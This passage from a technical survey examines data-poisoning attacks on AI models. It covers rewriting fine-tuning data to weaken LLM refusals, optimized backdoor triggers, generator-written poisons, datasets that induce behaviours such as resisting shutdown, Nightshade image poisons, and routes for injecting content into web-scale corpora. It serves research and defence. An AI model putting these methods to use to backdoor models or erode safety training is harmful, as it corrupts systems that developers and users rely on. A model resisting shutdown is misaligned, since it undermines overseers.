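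In poisoning terms, this method optimizes where to edit but chooses the new content heuristically. The replacement responses came from a pool of templates, and anyone reading them would see the behavior they were meant to train. Luo and colleagues present the work as a study of training data but warn that the technique could weaken a model's safeguards. They tested this on refusals of harmful requests with OLMo2-7B, their largest model. On all five benchmarks below, a higher score means safer behavior.

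| Change to the fine-tuning data | HarmBench | WildGuard | TrustLLM | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.937 | 0.763 | 0.792 | 0.693 |
| Delete the examples predicted to help refusal most | 0.825 | 0.947 | 0.738 | 0.784 | 0.667 |
| Rewrite those examples to oppose refusal | 0.416 | 0.514 | 0.445 | 0.334 | 0.567 |
| Rewrite random examples to oppose refusal | 0.631 | 0.677 | 0.573 | 0.346 | 0.520 |

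Rewriting randomly chosen examples weakened refusals substantially. Compared with random selection, choosing examples by influence roughly doubled the drop on HarmBench, made almost no difference on WildJailbreak, and did less harm on DAN. An attacker who can rewrite 2.5% of a fine-tuning dataset therefore gains something from influence functions, but can weaken refusals without them.

Luo and colleagues call Infusion the work most closely related to theirs. They judge that it changes behavior reliably only in vision, and Rosser and colleagues agree. Luo and colleagues also say that its effects on transformers and language models diminish further with longer training. That is plausible, but Infusion's retraining comparison used image classifiers.

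Their own experiments cover complete fine-tuning runs and so provide better evidence that edits can last through a training stage. Rewriting the examples predicted to help abstention often caused a large early shift that gradually decayed. Rewriting those predicted to harm it could have a slower effect that was still growing late in training, although this did not hold for every model. None of these tests measured whether the effects lasted through a later stage, such as preference training.

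Luo and colleagues also tried selecting examples whose internal representations most strongly indicated an unanswerable question. For weakening abstention, which is closer to what an attacker would want, this worked about as well as influence functions and did not require a Hessian. It was much less effective for strengthening abstention, probably because many of the selected responses already declined to answer.

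## Optimized poisons for fine-tuning language models

Luo and colleagues could retrain whole models to check their edits because fine-tuning runs are short. *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Qiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used 4,000 training examples in batches of 32 for two epochs, or 250 updates. At 100 tokens per example, such a run takes about $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP for a 7B model, about 1/600,000 of the compute for the 13B pretraining run in the earlier worked example. Even 800 outer steps with REPLAY, at 3.4 passes each, would take less than 0.5% of that pretraining run's compute, or about 1.5% if differentiating each update triples the work.

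The attacker also has less to guess than when a model is trained from scratch, because a developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model starts from weights that anyone can download rather than from random values. The attacker may know much of the clean data too, because developers often reuse public instruction datasets. Fine-tuning datasets are also small, so each poison makes up a larger share of the data. In Qiang and colleagues' experiments, 40 poisons made up 1% of the data, while 1% of the 13B model's pretraining corpus would be 2.6 billion tokens.

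These conditions help heuristic poisons as well. In *PoisonForge* (Sun, 2026), 10 poisoned examples among 1,000 produced an attack success rate above 70% on 11 of 12 open-weight models, in each model's most vulnerable configuration. Optimizing fine-tuning poisons is therefore justified only if it improves on a simple heuristic or achieves something a heuristic can't.

### Choosing examples with a cheap score

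In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model treat any text that mentions a trigger phrase, such as a film character's name, as positive. They considered higher-order gradients intractable for models with more than 10 billion parameters, so they optimized only which poisons to select from a set of candidates. They made the candidates by taking texts from existing datasets and using software to replace people's names with the trigger phrase.

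Their score comes from a much simpler model, a linear classifier that counts words and phrases. Let $x_T$ be the number of times the trigger appears in a text and $w_T$ the weight that the classifier gives it. If the attacker labels the text positive, the gradient for that weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -\frac{x_T}{1 + e^{w \cdot x}}$$

The gradient is largest when the trigger appears many times and $w \cdot x$ is very low, meaning the classifier scores the text as strongly negative. Wan and colleagues therefore ranked candidates by the trigger count minus a proxy language model's probability that the text is positive, after rescaling both to between 0 and 1.

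They fine-tuned T5 models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. With 100 mislabeled poisons, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that contained the trigger, averaged over 13 tasks absent from its training data. With 100 correctly labeled poisons, the rate was 55.6%.

Selecting poisons by score did not always beat selecting them at random. With 100 mislabeled poisons, random selection worked better on sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%) but much worse on toxicity tasks (37.7% against 70.7%). The average across all 13 tasks was about 70% for selection by score and 52% for random selection. Wan and colleagues did not report the same comparison for correctly labeled poisons, where careful selection might matter more.

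The score also makes the poisons easier to find, since it favors texts whose labels a model considers unlikely. Discarding the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss removed half of the mislabeled poisons, and retraining on the rest cut the misclassification rate to 35.2%. This worked only when the losses came from a model at the right stage of training. After six epochs the model had learned the poisons, and a defender would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to remove half of them.

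### Searching for a trigger

Qiang and colleagues optimized the trigger instead. Their method looks for one or two tokens that make the model more likely to give the attacker's answer when appended to an input. It uses gradients to shortlist tokens, as Wallace and colleagues did. The attacker then appends the trigger to 40 training examples, leaving their instructions and labels unchanged.

The search requires losses and gradients from the victim model, but it does not simulate the fine-tuning that follows. It finds a word that already pushes the model toward the wrong answer, and fine-tuning is supposed to strengthen that effect. Some of the measured success may therefore come from the word's existing effect rather than from the poisoning.

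The table compares the optimized trigger with a fixed nonsense string and with a word suggested by ChatGPT. Each figure is the percentage of the clean model's accuracy lost when the trigger is present. The tasks are judging film reviews and sorting requests into 18 domains.

| Model | Reviews: fixed string | Reviews: suggested word | Reviews: optimized | Domains: fixed string | Domains: suggested word | Domains: optimized |
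|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 47.3 | 19.9 | 40.7 | 57.9 | 85.6 | 82.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 39.8 | 38.4 | 47.2 | 55.7 | 82.1 | 81.3 |
| Flan-T5-3B | −1.2 | 0.1 | 47.6 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 65.7 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 0.0 | −2.0 | 54.6 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 76.0 |

An unoptimized trigger caused a larger drop than the optimized one in three of these eight comparisons, although Qiang and colleagues describe their attack as causing the largest drops. On the LLaMA models, at least one heuristic came close to the optimized trigger or beat it. On the Flan-T5 models, the optimized trigger worked and both heuristics failed almost completely. For the review figures, a drop near 50% is already a complete success, because a model that calls every review positive loses about half its accuracy. The 54.6% drop for Flan-T5-11B is higher only because the trigger also made the model misjudge about a fifth of the positive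 reviews, which the attacker did not want.

The backdoor did not last through further fine-tuning on clean examples. In a test with 60 poisons, this fine-tuning brought all four models back to at least 95% accuracy on negative reviews that contained the trigger.

### Training a generator to write the poisons

*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* optimizes the whole text of every training example and takes the training that follows into account. Its method, Dataset Policy Gradient (DPG), trains one language model to write data for another. The attacker, or anyone else using it, chooses a score $\Phi$ that can be differentiated with respect to the trained model's parameters. Each outer step has five parts:

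1. The generator, a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters, reads Wikipedia articles and writes four paraphrases of each.
2. A fresh copy of the target model trains on the paraphrases for 1, 8 or 96 updates.
3. The researchers measure $\Phi$ on the trained copy and compute a metagradient that gives every paraphrase its own score.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write paraphrases that scored above the others for the same article.
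5. The researchers discard the trained copy and start again.

To score a paraphrase $x_i$, they multiply its training loss by a weight $w_i$. All the weights equal 1, so they do not affect training, but REPLAY can still differentiate with respect to them. If $q_\lambda(x_i)$ is the probability that a generator with parameters $\lambda$ writes $x_i$, the score and the basic update direction for the generator are

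$$r_i = \left.\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}, \qquad \sum_i r_i\, \nabla_\lambda \log q_\lambda(x_i)$$

DPG takes the metagradient with respect to the weight, which is an ordinary number, and the second formula uses only the score of a finished text and the probability of generating it. Because no gradient passes through the tokens, DPG can score real text from the start and, unlike *Winter Soldier* and Infusion, never has to convert mixtures of tokens back into words.

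In its largest experiments, DPG used the metagradient to compute a separate reward for each of the 98,304 paraphrases in a training run. The alternative, training the target model on a dataset and rewarding the generator with a single measurement of $\Phi$, gives only one reward per run.

These rewards approximate the true gradient because making a text more likely has much the same effect as giving it more weight. If the generator becomes twice as likely to write a text, the text appears twice as often on average and contributes about as much as one copy with a weight of 2. The two methods match exactly on average but differ in how much they vary randomly between batches. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* proves that the resulting error is small when the learning rate is low relative to the number of updates. The proof assumes a convex loss and plain gradient descent, but the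 experiments that worked met neither assumption.

### Why the optimizer matters

When the target model takes a single step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, the score reduces to

$$r_i = \alpha\, \langle g_{\text{adv}},\ g_i \rangle$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient from training on $x_i$ and $g_{\text{adv}}$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss, $-\Phi$. This is the dot product behind gradient matching. Adam changes the calculation because it rescales every parameter's update. Let $g$ now be one parameter's total gradient over the batch, $g_i$ the part that comes from $x_i$, and $\varepsilon$ the small constant inside Adam's square root. In Adam's first update, the parameter moves in proportion to $u = g/\sqrt{g^2 + \varepsilon}$, so

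$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\varepsilon}{(g^2 + \varepsilon)^{3/2}}\; g_i$$

When the batch's gradient for a parameter is already large, adding an example whose gradient has the same sign barely changes the update. An example has more influence on parameters where the other examples' gradients nearly cancel. Its value therefore depends on the rest of the batch, and a dot product between two gradients omits this dependence. DPG includes it because the metagradient is computed by differentiating through whatever update rule the target model uses.

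Generators trained with Adam in the inner loop reached their targets, while those trained with plain gradient descent mostly failed, even after the researchers tried up to 14 learning rates. Plain gradient descent still gave a weaker but useful signal. Data from a generator trained with it to improve a model's Spanish cut the model's perplexity on Spanish stories from 204 to 54, although the generator had not learned to write in Spanish.

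### What the generators achieved

The researchers chose unusual targets to test how precisely training data can control a model. For the two images in the table, they looked at a small patch of weights in the model's output layer. Each weight stands for one pixel, which is black or white depending on whether training raised or lowered the weight.

| Target | Model trained on the data | Updates per inner loop | Outer steps | Result |
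|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 × 21 QR code in the weights | GPT-2 | 96 | 200 | A scannable code in the only run |
| 6 × 7 image of "67" in the weights | GPT-2 | 96 | 40 | Every pixel correct on the second run |
| Smaller output-layer weights overall | GPT-2 | 1, 8 or 96 | 960, 120 or 10 | A small reduction |
| Lower loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian stories | Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 120 | Generator learned the right language in all four cases |
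| Lower loss on a random 32-character identifier | Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 360 | Generator learned to write the identifier |

The researchers also trained "67" generators with inner loops of 1 and 8 updates, keeping the total number of examples the same. When a model trained on the generators' data for 96 updates, the image was imperfect. Longer inner loops generally gave more stable results, but the relationship was weak.

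The language and identifier experiments used a single update because the researchers lacked the compute for more. They report no GPU-hours, but the settings show how much text the method uses. In the QR code experiment, the generator wrote 98,304 paraphrases of up to 128 tokens at each of 200 outer steps. It therefore wrote up to 2.5 billion tokens to learn how to control whether each of 441 weights increased or decreased in a model with about 124 million parameters.

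How natural the text looks depends on the target. In the "67" experiment, the last printed sample is a clumsy but coherent biography of a rally co-driver, and nothing in it hints at the image. The generator that learned to shrink the weights ended up producing strings of unrelated words. The Spanish generator first drifted from biography into fiction, because the target text consisted of stories, and then switched to Spanish. Its last sample is a broken dialogue between invented characters, unrelated to the article it was supposed to paraphrase. The identifier generator prints the identifier and then unrelated algebra.

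In the last two cases, the optimization produced what a person would have written by hand, namely Spanish text to teach Spanish and the identifier to teach the identifier. For language, fine-tuning on 2,320 real stories also worked better, giving lower perplexity than training on 10 million mostly generated tokens for both models tested and in all four languages. DPG has a clearer advantage for the patterns in the weights, because nobody knows how to write by hand a biography that would produce a "67" there.

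The experiments did not reward natural text, and the researchers set the usual penalty for moving away from the generator's original behavior to zero. An attacker could restore that penalty or add a score for fluency, but this would probably make the poison somewhat less effective.

### What an attack would need

*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* presents DPG as a way to control synthetic training data, not as an attack. It briefly warns that adversaries might use DPG to craft subtle poisons that instill particular biases or behaviors. The experiments include no harmful behavior or trigger. The generator also writes all the training data in the inner loop, whereas a real attacker usually supplies only a small part of a model's training data.

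Mixing in clean data can weaken or reverse the effect. Suppose poisons make up a share $\rho$ of the data. Let $a$ be the amount by which an average poison raises $\Phi$ in one small step of plain gradient descent, and $b$ the amount by which an average clean example lowers it. The score rises only if

$$\rho\, a > (1 - \rho)\, b$$

When 1% of the training examples are poisons, each poison must push the weights at least 99 times as hard as an average clean example pushes back. This would be a serious problem for the "67", because ordinary text also moves the weights that encode it, and a pixel flips wherever the clean data outweighs the poisons. A backdoor is easier to implant because clean text rarely contains the trigger, so $b$ may be close to zero.

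Only the 10-million-token test mixed in other data. About a tenth of its training data was ordinary web text, and the run lasted roughly 150 updates, although the generator had optimized for a single update. The Spanish data cut perplexity on Spanish stories from 204 to 31. It also worked on the base version of Llama 3.2, which the generator had never trained against, cutting perplexity from 163 to 20. So the effect can last beyond a single update and carry over to a closely related model. But the victim of an attack would train on something like 1% generated text and 99% clean text.

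An attacker could prepare for this by including clean data like the victim's in the inner loop and scoring only the generated examples. The generator would then learn to write text that works when mixed with clean data. The attacker would have to guess the victim's dataset, starting model, learning rate and number of epochs reasonably well, which is easier for fine-tuning than for pretraining. No experiment in the paper tests how accurate the guess has to be.

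The attacker also has to express a harmful behavior as a differentiable score. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, did this by writing two kinds of answer to each test question, $y^+$ showing the behavior and $y^-$ neutral:

$$\Phi = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

They trained a DPG generator on this score to rewrite the responses in real fine-tuning examples, then filtered the results with language models that judged how natural each dataset looked and how hard its effect was to predict. They wanted to study unexpected side effects of training, such as resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. DPG and three other methods produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each, and many of these datasets also affected models from other families. Machine-learning researchers examined 64 of the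 datasets and correctly identified an induced behavior in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was correct in 86%.

This is better evidence that optimized data can change a model's behavior without containing examples of that behavior, but some of the effects may be weak, because a dataset qualified if the behavior appeared in at least three responses and at a rate above the upper end of the original model's 95% confidence interval. Ye and colleagues searched with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it on each dataset alone, so they did not test whether the effects survive mixing with clean data.

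In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that optimized fine-tuning examples weakened safety training in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, even after the data was filtered for quality, and that the effect transferred to larger models.

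## Image poisons optimized against a frozen encoder

In most attempts to optimize whole poisoned texts, much of the effort goes into estimating how training on the text will change the model. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) attacked text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts, without simulating training or differentiating through it. Their poisons make a model draw the wrong thing whenever an everyday word appears in the prompt, for example a cat for every mention of a dog. They also released the method as a free app for artists, so the attacker is often an artist who poisons their own pictures before posting them, to deter developers from training on them without permission.

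### Disguising a mislabeled image

The simplest way to teach a model that "dog" means cat is to pair captions about dogs with pictures of cats, but a person or an automatic filter can easily spot the mismatch. Nightshade produces pairs that look correct but have nearly the same effect on training.

Most of the models that Shan and colleagues attacked are latent diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image step by step, guided by a caption. To save compute, a latent diffusion model works on a compressed representation of each image instead of its pixels. A separate network, the encoder, computes this representation and stays fixed while the diffusion model trains. To poison a concept such as "dog", the attacker takes three steps:

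1. Collect real captioned photographs of dogs, rank the captions by how closely a text encoder associates them with "dog", and draw a random sample from the top 5,000.
2. Choose an unrelated concept, such as "cat", and have an open text-to-image model generate typical pictures of it, called anchor images.
3. Pair each dog photograph $x$ with an anchor $x^a$, and search for a faint change $\delta$ that makes the encoder represent the photograph like the anchor.

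With $F$ as the encoder, the third step solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x^a) \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \mu \max\big(\lVert\delta\rVert_{\text{LPIPS}} - p,\; 0\big)$$

LPIPS measures how different two images look to a person, $p$ is the permitted difference, and $\mu$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. The attacker then posts the altered photograph with its original, truthful caption $t$.

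If the match were perfect, the training loss would satisfy

$$L_{\text{train}}(t, F(x+\delta);\ \theta) = L_{\text{train}}(t, F(x^a);\ \theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

so the poison would push the diffusion model exactly as the mislabeled cat would, at every point in training. Gradient matching secures a similar push at only one setting of the parameters. In practice, the limit on visible changes keeps Nightshade's match approximate.

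Image poisons optimized against a frozen encoder use feature collision, which failed against small classifiers trained from scratch. It can work here because the encoder's features do not change during training, even if the diffusion model that uses them starts from random parameters.

The attacker doesn't need an inner loop because they already know which data would work and only have to disguise it. Each image took 500 optimization steps, or 94 seconds on one GPU, so 100 poisons take about 2.6 hours. That time doesn't depend on the size of the victim model or its dataset. The Nightshade app also relies on pretrained models, which it downloads when a user first installs it, according to the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*.

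### What optimization adds to plain mislabeling

Shan and colleagues trained one latent diffusion model from scratch on a million captioned images. They also continued training three pretrained models, Stable Diffusion V2, DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), on 100,000 new images each (the paper's appendix gives 50,000). SDXL, with 2.6 billion parameters, was then the newest Stable Diffusion model. The team attacked 121 objects and art styles and counted an attack as successful when CLIP, used as a classifier, assigned the generated image to a concept other than the one prompted. This happened less than 8% of the time with clean models.

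| Type of poison | Poisons per concept | Victim | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled pairs | 500 | Trained from scratch | 77% |
| Mislabeled pairs | 1,000 | Trained from scratch | 92% |
| Mislabeled pairs | 750 | Pretrained models | 85% |
| Nightshade | 50 | All four models | 70–80% |
| Nightshade | 100 | SDXL | 85% |
| Nightshade | 200 | SDXL | 91–96%, depending on the experiment |

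Reaching 85% took 100 Nightshade images or 750 mislabeled ones. Shan and colleagues describe this as an order-of-magnitude reduction, which slightly overstates the 7.5-fold difference.

Pixel optimization probably accounts for little of this reduction in the number of poisons. At best, it makes a dog photograph work as well as the anchor image it imitates. The reduction more likely comes from the choice of captions and anchors. Ordinary pictures and captions vary so much that their gradients partly cancel, whereas Nightshade's captions all center on one concept and its anchors are all typical pictures of another. Glaze, Shan and colleagues' earlier tool for disguising an artist's style, also optimizes pixels against an encoder, but their attack using it needed 800 poisons per concept, about as many as plain mislabeling. An attacker who did not care about detection could post the unaltered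 anchors with the same captions. The comparison omits this heuristic attack, so it does not isolate what optimization contributes.

Optimization clearly helps once the developer filters the data. Collectors of web images routinely use a model to score how well each caption matches its image, and discard the poor matches. A filter of this kind, set to discard 10% of clean data, caught 89% of the mislabeled pairs but only 47% of the Nightshade images. If those rates hold for any number of poisons, an attacker would have to post about 6,800 mislabeled pairs to get 750 past the filter, but only about 190 Nightshade images to get 100 past it. Filtering would therefore increase Nightshade's advantage from a factor of 7.5 to about 36.

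### Few images per concept

A hundred images can affect a model trained on hundreds of millions. Shan and colleagues attribute this to concept sparsity, their term for the fact that most concepts appear in only a small share of the training data. In LAION-Aesthetic, an open dataset of 600 million captioned images, only about 0.1% of the captions mention dogs, and more than 92% of nouns appear with fewer than 240,000 images each. The attacker therefore has to outweigh only the clean images of the chosen concept and closely related concepts.

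In a test on the model trained from scratch, adding clean images related to the target raised the number of poisons needed for a 90% success rate. That number rose in proportion to the related clean images, averaging about 2% of them. For image models, then, the poisons' share of a concept's images matters, even if their share of the whole dataset is tiny.

The pretrained models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related images, and the same 2% of that is nearly 20,000 poisons. A hundred were enough against SDXL because they entered a short additional round of training. If related images were as common there as in pretraining, 100,000 new images would include only about 160 for a typical concept. The experiment shows that a few poisons can corrupt a large model during an update, but it gives no reason to expect the same number to work against the original pretraining. Developers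 did update models this way, and SDXL 1.0 continued from version 0.9, but artists cannot choose which round of training their pictures enter.

Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion V2 with 500 images and then trained it on another 200,000 clean images, after which the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. The attack also affected related words, so a user could not avoid a poisoned "dog" by asking for a "puppy". With 100 poisons, it succeeded 85% of the time for the target word, 76% for its closest neighbors and 5% for distant concepts, which is within the error rate of a clean model.

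Shan and colleagues claim that many separate attacks can together ruin a model for every prompt. After they poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, SDXL's score for matching images to prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, where random noise scores 0.20. The damage is much less surprising given that these 25,000 poisons, added to 100,000 clean images, would make up a fifth of the data. Similar damage to the model trained from scratch took 500 poisoned concepts, with poisons making up nearly 5% of its data.

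### Reliance on a similar encoder

The poisons also have to work on an encoder that the attacker may never have used. Shan and colleagues computed 200 poisons per concept with each of their four models and tested them on all four. The success rate was 87–96% when attacker and victim used the same model and 72–90% when they used different ones. Poisons made with SDXL worked best on other models.

All four were open research models of the same period, so this is limited evidence about other designs, and the filtering experiment gives a reason to doubt that the result extends to all of them. Shan and colleagues attribute Nightshade's success against the filter to a difference in the filter's image encoder, which had learned to match pictures with captions and whose output barely changed when the perturbations were added. If a text-to-image model used an encoder that resistant, the altered photograph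 would act as an ordinary, correctly captioned picture of a dog. Some later image generators also depart from the diffusion design. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's GPT-4o image model as autoregressive, meaning that it generates an image piece by piece, with an architecture that OpenAI has not disclosed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well poisons made on an open encoder would work on it.

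### Why text has no equivalent

Nightshade depends on a difference between what a person sees and what the model trains on. A 512 × 512 photograph has 786,432 color values, and by shifting all of them slightly, the attacker can cause a large change in the encoder's representation of the image.

Ordinary language models have no comparable stage between the text and training. Their tokenizer only splits text into pieces that can be joined to restore the original, so a harmless sentence reaches the model as the same harmless sentence. The vectors that represent the tokens are parameters of the model, so when a model is pretrained from scratch, they do not exist until training begins. Look-alike letters and invisible characters are a partial exception, because they change the tokens without visibly changing the text. But they do not make one sentence tokenize as a completely different one, and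 a developer can normalize them away.

The training objective also differs. In an image-caption pair, Nightshade leaves the caption truthful and hides the mismatch in the image. In language-model pretraining, the same text is both the input and the prediction target, so an attacker who wants to teach something the text does not state has to rely on its indirect effect on the parameters, as *Winter Soldier* and Infusion do.

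Even attacks on models that combine images and text tend to leave the text unoptimized. Nightshade selects existing captions. *Shadowcast* (2024) attacks vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It uses one model to caption an image and a second to rephrase the caption to stress the concept the attacker wants.

### Detection and removal

Shan and colleagues tried other defenses, with little success. Discarding the images with the highest training loss caught 47% of the poisons, and looking for unusual gradients caught less than 32%. Each method also wrongly flagged 10% of clean images. Writing new captions for every image lowered the attack's success rate by less than 6%, because the captioning model usually recognized the dog in the poisoned photograph and wrote "dog" again, which restored the harmful pairing. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack that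 poisons captioning models themselves to corrupt the data of downstream image models.

None of these detectors had been trained on Nightshade images. The Nightshade app is public, so a developer can run it on clean pictures to make as many examples as they need. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector this way. In the paper's tests, it identified 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones, and then removed the poison.

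*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) explains how LightShed detects and removes perturbations. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and produces an image from the compressed version, learns to discard the picture's content and output only the perturbation. LightShed measures how much information that output contains, flags the image if the amount exceeds a threshold, and subtracts the perturbation. This is possible because the perturbations are regular. Martin and colleagues found that those of Nightshade and Glaze follow the picture's content instead of spreading out like random noise, and that applying protections one after another made the perturbations easier to detect.

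Removing the poison from a picture is worse for artists than detecting it, because a developer who can clean the picture can still train on it. Shan and colleagues had argued that even a perfect detector would serve the artists' purpose, since developers would leave the flagged pictures out of their training data.

Some removal methods require no examples of the poison. One adds random noise to a picture, then runs a model that sharpens noisy images, which tends to erase faint patterns. After researchers used this method against Glaze, its developers released version 2.1, which they said was more resistant. *GLEAN* (2024) then trained a removal model on version 2.1 and reported promising results.

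Pleimling and colleagues used general-purpose image-editing models, with instructions as simple as "Denoise the image", to remove protective changes made by six schemes. The models outperformed LightShed on one of these schemes, Mist, which is meant to prevent style imitation. Nightshade was not among the six, so the result is only indirect evidence about it. For two of the schemes, they also included the denoiser in the optimization of the protective changes, but it could still remove them. More capable editing models generally removed more. Anyone who protects images this way is at a lasting disadvantage, because a picture already copied from the web keeps its old protection while the removal tools improve.

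### Whether deployed models were affected

There appears to be no public measurement showing that Nightshade has changed the output of a commercial model. Shan and colleagues ran all their attacks on models they had trained or updated themselves. TRT World's *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats* quotes the illustrator Paloma McClain, who predicted before the release that Nightshade would have a noticeable effect if enough artists took part.

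Shan and colleagues counted 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in five days, and in 2025 the University of Cambridge put the combined total for Nightshade and Glaze at almost nine million. We cannot tell from downloads how many poisoned pictures people posted, how many entered a training set, or whether artists who poisoned the same concept steered it toward the same wrong one, as in every experiment in the Nightshade paper. If some turned "dog" into a cat and others into a toaster, their poisons would partly cancel out. When a model draws dogs correctly, an outsider without access to the developer's training data cannot tell whether there were too few poisons to matter, a filter removed them, or they did not work on the model's encoder.

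## Getting content into web-scale training data

An effective poison still has to get into a training set, but the attacks described so far mostly assume that the attacker can already alter some of the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider with little money could alter it without guessing which parts of the web a developer will collect. One targets image datasets and the other targets encyclopedia text, and both depend on timing.

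### Lists of links

LAION-400M, a dataset of 408 million captioned images, is distributed as a list of web addresses and captions. Maintainers of such datasets publish addresses because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, and each user downloads the images separately. Whoever controls an address can change the image there after the list is published. Control often changes hands, because anyone can register a domain name once its owner stops paying for it. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content.

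"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports a 2022 check of every domain in ten datasets. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, released in 2021, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010. New datasets were vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have controlled about 0.1% of its images by buying $1,000 worth of expired domains. Its creators had spent nearly a year collecting the images, and some domains had expired in the meantime. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, would have cost $60 a year.

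This attack matters only if people still download the images. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every image request with an error message, and logged the requests. By a deliberately strict count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The researchers also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

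"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" tested the effect of poisoning by training one CLIP model on its own copy of LAION-400M with some images replaced. Each of ten attacks paired a picture with a wrong label and put that picture in 1,000 entries whose captions contained the label. The model gave the chosen wrong label to six of the ten pictures. Ten more attacks, each with a different picture, tried to make a safety filter mistake harmless images for explicit ones, and nine succeeded. Each attack altered 0.00025% of the dataset. All 20 attacks shared one training run, so the success rates are rough.

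These are heuristic poisons. The attacker pairs an exact copy of the target image with captions that they can choose but not edit. Anyone who looked at a pair would see that the image and caption don't match, but nobody checks hundreds of millions of images by hand. $60 buys about 40 times as many images as one target needs, although only some will have suitable captions, so a more efficient poison would save very little money.

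### Encyclopedia snapshots

Developers who train on Wikipedia use the complete copies it publishes twice a month, because it forbids them to crawl the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but if the article is copied first, the false text stays in that copy permanently. An attacker can make the edit just before the copying process reaches the article, an attack that Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

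Wikipedia's snapshot process is regular enough that an attacker could usually predict when it would copy each article to within about half an hour. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" compares these predictions with 18 months of editing records, in which about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. It estimates that an attacker could get changes into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages analyzed, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

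The researchers never edited Wikipedia, so these are estimates from public records. They made several cautious assumptions, including that the attacker tries each article only once, but they left out account bans and limits on editing speed, which they expect would keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. They give no price for this route. Editing is free, but the attacker would have to make many edits without getting blocked.

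"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, but it doesn't test a language model trained on altered articles. Wikipedia made up 1.5% of the Pile, an open text corpus, so 6.5% of its articles would be about 0.1% of that corpus, assuming articles of average length. Adding one paragraph to each of those articles would change much less of the corpus.

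### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every image. A hash is a short code that changes if even one pixel does, so a user's software can discard any download whose hash doesn't match the published one. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with hashes, and the researchers added an optional check to the most popular download tool.

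Checking images against their original hashes stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also discards harmless images that a website has resized or recompressed. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would therefore discard more than 60% of the available data, which explains why LAION-400M's maintainers left it optional. Three other large datasets were released without hashes after the researchers first published their findings.

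"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" suggests copying Wikipedia articles in random order over a full day, and estimates that this would protect about 90% of them from a single edit at a random time. As an alternative, it suggests holding each copy for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. The paper reports that researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but it does not report that Wikimedia changed the process.

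Later work often cites "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" as evidence that an attacker can get text into a pretraining corpus. Hu and colleagues cite it for their agent backdoor, which needs poisoned documents to enter a web crawl. But split-view poisoning applies to datasets distributed as lists of links, and frontrunning applies to Wikipedia. Most pretraining text comes from general crawls, which developers filter heavily before training.

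### From a web comment to the corpus

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, as propaganda campaigns do, but aims them at crawlers instead of people. The attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will collect, so they can only post widely.

The researchers used a method they call HALFLIFE to estimate how many comments would reach the training data. It multiplies a comment's chances of passing each stage. They looked for comment sections in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most open text corpora. They then replaced real comments in the archived pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, without posting anything on live websites. Finally, they ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools behind Dolma 3,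 the corpus used to train the open Olmo 3 models.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives the conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
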